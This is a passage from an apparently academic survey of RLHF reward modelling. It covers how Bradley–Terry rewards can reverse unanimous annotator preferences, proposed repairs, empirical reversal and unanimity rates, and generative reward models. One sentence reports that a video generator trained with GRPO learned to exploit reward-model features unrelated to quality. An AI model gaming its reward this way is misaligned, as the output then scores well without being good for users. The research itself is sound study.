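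Corrections exist only for responses in the data, so only the linear part can score new text, and on its own it may violate the axioms. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with a single feature, whose values for $y_1$ to $y_4$ are −3, −2, −1 and 60. The only annotator ranks the responses $y_3$, $y_2$, $y_4$, $y_1$. With $\eta = 1$, the smallest total slack is 3.03, achieved with a negative weight that reverses four of the annotator's six pairwise preferences, whereas a positive weight would reverse only two.

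The objective therefore includes a second term, $\lambda\sum u_{yy'}$, where $u_{yy'}$ is 1 if the linear part fails to separate a pair in $\mathcal{P}$ by at least $\eta$ and 0 otherwise. Increasing $\lambda$ never increases the number of failures, and the number reaches its minimum once $\lambda$ is large enough. Because programs with yes-or-no variables are hard to solve, the practical version sets $u_{yy'}$ to the amount by which the gap falls short of $\eta$. In the one-feature example, $\lambda = 30$ makes the weight positive and increases the slack to 4.95. However large $\lambda$ is, the slack stays below $(\eta + \Delta\sqrt d)\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the largest distance between the feature vectors of a constrained pair.

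### When no correction is needed

A positive slack does not prove that a linear reward is inadequate. Let $\kappa$ be the largest margin that a linear reward with weights between −1 and 1 can achieve on all pairs in $\mathcal{P}$ at once. If $\kappa$ is positive, the optimal slack is zero exactly when $\eta \le \kappa$.

In the six-response example, the weights (0.25, 1) are the best for this purpose and give $\kappa = 0.025$. If developers set $\eta = 0.08$ instead, the slack program chooses the weights (0.8, 1) with a total slack of 0.11. Its linear part then scores *c′* below *c*, which again reverses the unanimous preference even though a linear reward could have respected it. Penalising failures doesn't help for any $\lambda$, because both versions of the penalty count a correct gap of less than 0.08 as a failure. Developers should therefore calculate $\kappa$ before setting $\eta$,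 which takes one more linear program.

There is also a test that does not depend on the margin. A linear reward can order all the pairs in $\mathcal{P}$ correctly unless some weights $\mu_{yy'} \ge 0$, not all zero, satisfy

$$\sum_{(y,y')\in\mathcal{P}} \mu_{yy'}\,(x_y - x_{y'}) = 0.$$

If such weights exist, the reward gaps weighted by $\mu$ must add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. In the earlier example of three responses with a single feature equal to 0, 1 and 2, the middle response cannot be ranked first because its feature differences from the other two, 1 − 0 and 1 − 2, add up to zero. Such weights never exist when there are at most $d+1$ responses and their feature vectors are affinely independent. Training sets usually contain far more responses than features, so developers have to run the test.

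### What the annotators would have to reveal

The repairs need different information about annotators.

| Repair | What the data must show | Assumption about annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | The majority's choice on each pair | None |
| LCPO | The majority's choice and the unanimous pairs | Each has a linear ranking |
| Uniform comparisons | Individual choices, without names | Each has a linear ranking, and all judge the same mix of pairs |
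| Slack | The majority's choice and the unanimous pairs | Each has a consistent ranking |

Halpern and colleagues describe a standard dataset as recording a prompt, the response an annotator preferred and the one the annotator rejected. Xiao and colleagues say each pair usually has only one label, in which case developers can't tell a unanimous preference from a narrow majority. Treating every label as unanimous would be worse than having no constraint, because labels from different people can form a cycle, and then no reward can satisfy the program, even with slack.

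Ge and colleagues note that LCPO needs only the majority directions and unanimous pairs, not complete rankings, and that sampling could approximate them. Sampling works much better for majorities than for unanimity, which a few extra votes cannot establish. If the population splits 60 to 40 on a pair, three randomly chosen annotators will still all agree 28% of the time. Even if 20 out of 20 agree, a dissenting share of up to 14% is compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level.

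Uniform comparisons fit existing data best because the total loss is the same whether or not developers know who made each choice. However, developers have to assign comparisons to annotators at random, and the guarantee depends on preferences being linear, which developers cannot confirm from single anonymous labels.

Keeping each person's answers together under an anonymous identifier would help the other repairs. Ge and colleagues suggest fitting a weight vector to each annotator's choices and using it to predict a complete ranking. Halpern and colleagues report that in linear models, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the population's distribution of weight vectors, but one is not. Developers could then work out which preferences everyone shares, including those between responses nobody has compared.

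If the annotators are written principles, developers can get the same information directly by having an AI model judge every pair by every principle. The model's mistakes would count as votes, so a single misjudgment could hide a unanimous preference or create a false one.

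## How often it happens and what it costs

The repairs need labels that developers rarely collect. Whether they are worth the expense depends on how often a fitted reward contradicts all its annotators and how much users lose when it does. The theorems show only that such a reversal is possible, not how frequent or harmful it is.

### Five people ranking four statements

The most direct evidence comes from Nasipuri and colleagues. They used rankings that Google DeepMind collected for the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help people with different opinions find common ground. In each of 2,710 groups, five people ranked four machine-written statements on one question. In each trial, Nasipuri and colleagues drew 500 questions with 2,000 statements in all, and used a pretrained sentence encoder to turn each statement and its question into 768 fixed features. They fitted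 one linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss and two with the slack program, one with its penalty for failures of the linear part and one without. They scored only the linear part, without the corrections.

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Slack program without the penalty | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack program with the penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

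These figures and the overall error rates imply that about a quarter of the roughly 3,000 pairs were unanimous. In an average trial, Bradley–Terry reversed about 17 of these roughly 760 unanimous pairs, and the better program reversed about three. If a question's top-scoring statement is one that all five people liked less than another, that question contains a reversed unanimous pair, so this happened for at most about 17 of the 500 questions. Reversals of ordinary majorities were much more common, at about one per question.

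Nasipuri and colleagues scored each method on the same pairs they had used to fit it, so the results don't show how well either method would rank new statements. They also kept every Bradley–Terry weight between −1 and 1 and stopped the optimiser after at most 100 iterations, so the resulting rewards may fall short of the best fit that the theorems describe.

Their additional experiments make the slack program look less impressive. They compressed the features to smaller numbers of dimensions and remeasured the reversals of unanimous pairs. Each question has four statements, and therefore three independent reward differences, so 500 questions have 1,500. Dividing 1,500 by the number of weights gives a rough idea of how restricted the reward is.

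| Questions | Features | Reward differences per weight | Reversed by Bradley–Terry | Reversed by the slack program with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 12 | 14.9% | 13.7% |
| 100 | 100 | 3 | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 150 | 10 | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 500 | 500 | 3 | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 500 | 768 | 2 | 2.2% | 0.4% |

For each number of questions, both methods reversed more unanimous pairs when they had fewer features. With 500 questions and 150 to 500 features, Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the program did. A likely reason is that Bradley–Terry takes the vote margin into account. When two rewards are nearly equal, a five-to-nothing vote pushes them apart five times as strongly as a three-to-two vote, whereas the program applies the same penalty for getting either pair wrong. Bradley–Terry therefore gives up narrow majorities first, which would also explain why it reverses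 so many of them.

The program leads clearly only with 768 features. At that size, a linear reward has one weight for every two reward differences, so it can fit many rankings closely even if the fit doesn't generalize to other statements. A test on new questions would show how much of the lead remains.

Nasipuri and colleagues also created artificial annotators by shuffling a ranking that a linear reward could express. With 11 annotators, 50 responses and 25 features, Bradley–Terry reversed more unanimous and majority pairs than either program, and the difference grew as the annotators disagreed more. But strong disagreement leaves few unanimous pairs to reverse. If all 11 rankings are random, each pair has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a unanimous vote, so 1,225 pairs include about one unanimous pair on average. The reversal rate for unanimous pairs at that extreme is therefore based on about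 two dozen pairs across the 20 runs.

### A simulation of the counterexample

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) simulated the six-response counterexample of Ge and colleagues, with 60% of annotators in the majority. Each copy is 0.01 less firm than its original, and *c′* is also 0.02 warmer than *c*, so both groups score *c′* higher. Simulated annotators labelled each pair between 5 and 2,000 times and sometimes made mistakes. Rawat then compared a linear Bradley–Terry fit with LCPO, the repair that fills the ranking from the top.

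With 2,000 comparisons per pair, Bradley–Terry violated both Pareto optimality and PMC in all 30 runs. It failed less often with little data, because a noisy fit sometimes produces the right order by chance. LCPO satisfied Pareto optimality at every sample size, and PMC with 100 or more comparisons per pair.

LCPO could rank the pair correctly in all 30 runs only because it was given the unanimous preference as a constraint, information that developers would lack. In this simulation, annotators make more mistakes when two responses have similar scores, and each picks *c′* over *c* only 62% of the time. With five labels, the majority would favor *c* in about 28% of runs.

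Both methods also put the same response, *a*, first. The minority scores it −2, their lowest score among the six responses. Rawat concludes that the simulation confirms the difference in axioms but shows no gain in the top-ranked response. The harm further down the ranking is also tiny. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts *c* only about 0.003 above *c′*, so at $\beta = 10$ training raises the odds of *c* over *c′* by about 3%. Annotators would hardly notice, since their scores for *c* and *c′* differ by 0.01, while the majority's scores for *a* and *c* differ by 3.

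### How often annotators are unanimous

Suppose each annotator independently prefers the better of two responses with probability 0.9. Two annotators then agree 82% of the time and all five in a group of five agree 59% of the time, but all hundred in a group of a hundred agree on about one pair in 38,000. Under this assumption, Pareto optimality would hardly ever apply to a large pool of annotators.

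For two annotators, the model roughly matches recent data. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, reports that human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time on 300 samples. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons and agreed on 78%.

In datasets with more annotators per comparison, annotators are unanimous less often than the model predicts. *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in language models, collected three labels for each comparison. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected five for each pair of images. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between language models' answers, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts.

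| Data | Annotators | All agree | Prediction at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SocialArena* | 3 | 39% | 73% |
| MultiPref, from Jha | 4 | about 21% | 66% |
| Habermas Machine, from Nasipuri and colleagues | 5 | about 25% | 59% |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (images) | 5 | 42% | 59% |

The rows are not fully comparable. *SocialArena* offered annotators four labels, and MultiPref and the image data allowed ties. More labels give annotators more ways to disagree, and a shared "tie" counts as agreement although it isn't a unanimous preference.

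The image data also show why the model underestimates how often large groups are unanimous. If every pair had the same rate of dissent, a unanimity rate of 42% would imply that at least four of five annotators agreed on 82% of pairs, but they did so on only 66%. Disagreement must be concentrated on some pairs, while nearly everyone agrees on others. A hundred annotators could still all prefer a fluent answer to gibberish. Reward models probably rank most such pairs correctly already, because the difference is large and similar comparisons are common in the data.

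Unanimity in a small group may also depend on who is in it. In 2,885 MultiPref comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers' shared label differed from the experts' in 23.6% of these comparisons, including 9.2% in which the two groups chose opposite winners. A reward that matched every unanimous expert preference would therefore contradict a unanimous crowdworker preference in about 265 comparisons.

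Few developers could check their own data for reversals. Jha points out that preference datasets with several annotators per comparison seldom keep the individual labels. PRISM, a dataset of conversations, has one participant per conversation, so no two people judge the same item. HelpSteer2, which developers use to train reward models, contains only combined scores.

### When the annotators are written principles

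Unanimity is much more common when the annotators are a few written principles. Two unrelated principles agree on half of all pairs by chance, three on a quarter, and ten on 0.2%. Principles that conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes do, agree less often than this, and related principles agree more often.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* connects this case to actual training methods. Anthropic first asked human annotators to judge responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It later developed Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the comparisons.

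Another reason to take agreement among principles more seriously than agreement among people is that the principles can be the developer's complete list. If one answer is better under all three principles on such a list, no way of weighing them could justify ranking it lower. Three annotators are only a sample from a larger population, and their agreement may be an accident of who took part.

The assumption of linear preferences is also more plausible for principles. Hollender and Kraiczy appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that some high-level concepts correspond roughly to directions in a model's internal features. Harmlessness might correspond to such a direction, but a person's overall taste in answers is less likely to, because it combines many concerns and varies with the prompt.

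People may still disagree about an answer when all the principles favor it. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is made by combining views about which principles matter, and that somebody has to decide what to do when the principles conflict. If no principle mentions tone, an answer can be better by every principle and still annoy most users with its tone.

### What strong optimisation does to a small error

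Users see the trained model's answers, not its rewards, so a reversed pair harms them only if it changes those answers. Strong optimisation can make a small reversal matter a great deal or not at all, depending on where it occurs in the ranking.

If the base model in the original six-response example gives all six responses equally often, then at $\beta = 10$ the trained model gives *a* or *a′* almost every time. Together, *c* and *c′* make up about one answer in 11,000, so reversing their order makes practically no difference. If we add *w*, the response that every annotator prefers to *a*, and keep the same reward, the trained model answers *a* nearly half of the time and *w* only about a fifth of the time. The reward gap between *a* and *w* is less than 0.08, but it affects a large share of the answers users read.

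Some training algorithms amplify small gaps in another way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of large open models, states that its developers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and favours those whose reward is above the group's average. In its usual form, GRPO also divides each reward's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in a group of one *c* and one *c′*, a gap of 0.003 produces the same push towards *c* as a gap of 3. A reversal between similar answers can therefore affect training strongly when most of the sampled answers are alike, as they may be once a model has settled on one way of responding.

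*SoliReward* (2025) found a related problem in video generation. It compared a standard Bradley–Terry reward model with one that also learned from ties. The two had similar accuracy on pairs, but training with the second produced better videos. The standard model gave noticeably different scores to videos of similar quality, especially among the best ones. During GRPO training, the video generator learned to exploit features behind these differences that had little to do with quality. Text may behave differently, but this result is a reason to be cautious about judging a reward model by the percentage of pairs it reverses. Nasipuri and colleagues count a reversal near the bottom of the ranking the same as one at the top, and they did not train a language model on the resulting rewards.

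### Where developers still use Bradley–Terry rewards

The Bradley–Terry loss remains common. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) calls it part of the standard recipe for reward modelling in RLHF. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA used it to train a reward model on human comparisons. The reward model was built from a language model with 72 billion parameters, plus a linear layer that outputs a single score.

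A smaller experiment, in *OR Else* (2026), comes closer to the setting of the theorems. The researchers froze a language model with about a billion parameters and trained only a small network on top of its features. Hollender and Kraiczy's second theorem covers this kind of network, which has one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units. But the construction in their proof uses about 200 million responses for a network this wide, while the researchers trained on 8,000 pairs.

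Several developers of open models have moved to *generative reward models*, which are language models that read the answers and often reason about them before giving a verdict. The developers use these verdicts in different ways, which affects whether unanimity is preserved.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains a reward model to estimate how likely each answer is to beat a fixed reference answer, using a loss similar to the one for ordinary scalar rewards. If the estimates were exact population shares, an answer that everyone prefers to another would never score lower, for the same reason as with Borda scores. But the two could tie if both always beat the reference. The choice of reference also affects how answers rank. In the example of red, green and blue, red scores higher than blue when green is the reference, but blue scores higher when red is.

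NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) replaces the scalar reward model with one that compares every pair of answers the language model samples for a prompt. The results are combined into a score for each answer. If that score is an average, it estimates how often the answer beats the current model's other answers, which is the reward NLHF would use if the current model were its own opponent. NVIDIA also adds adjustments that favour shorter answers, so the full training objective is not a pure preference game.

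DeepSeek's developers stopped using scalar reward models on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Instead, they write rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good response, and the language model being trained judges responses against them. If the judge scores each criterion separately and the scores are added with positive weights, an answer that is better on every criterion gets the higher total unless the judge makes a scoring mistake. If the judge gives only a single overall verdict, such an answer is not guaranteed to win.

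These reports describe open models, so they don't show how common Bradley–Terry rewards are at companies that keep their models closed.

No published study appears to compare reward-trained and Nash-trained models on pairs on which all annotators agree. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), on the mathematics of these methods, compares the two using the win rate from Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiment. It also notes that Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) requires solving a harder optimisation problem.

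A win rate cannot show whether either model respects unanimity. Suppose everyone prefers answer *a* to answer *d*, and one model always answers *a* while another answers *a* 90% of the time and *d* 10% of the time. If identical answers count as half a win, the first model wins 55% of comparisons, and switching to it makes nobody worse off. A model would also win 55% of comparisons if 55% of annotators preferred its answer to every prompt and the remaining 45% preferred the other model's. Switching to the winner would then leave 45% of annotators with an answer they like less every time.
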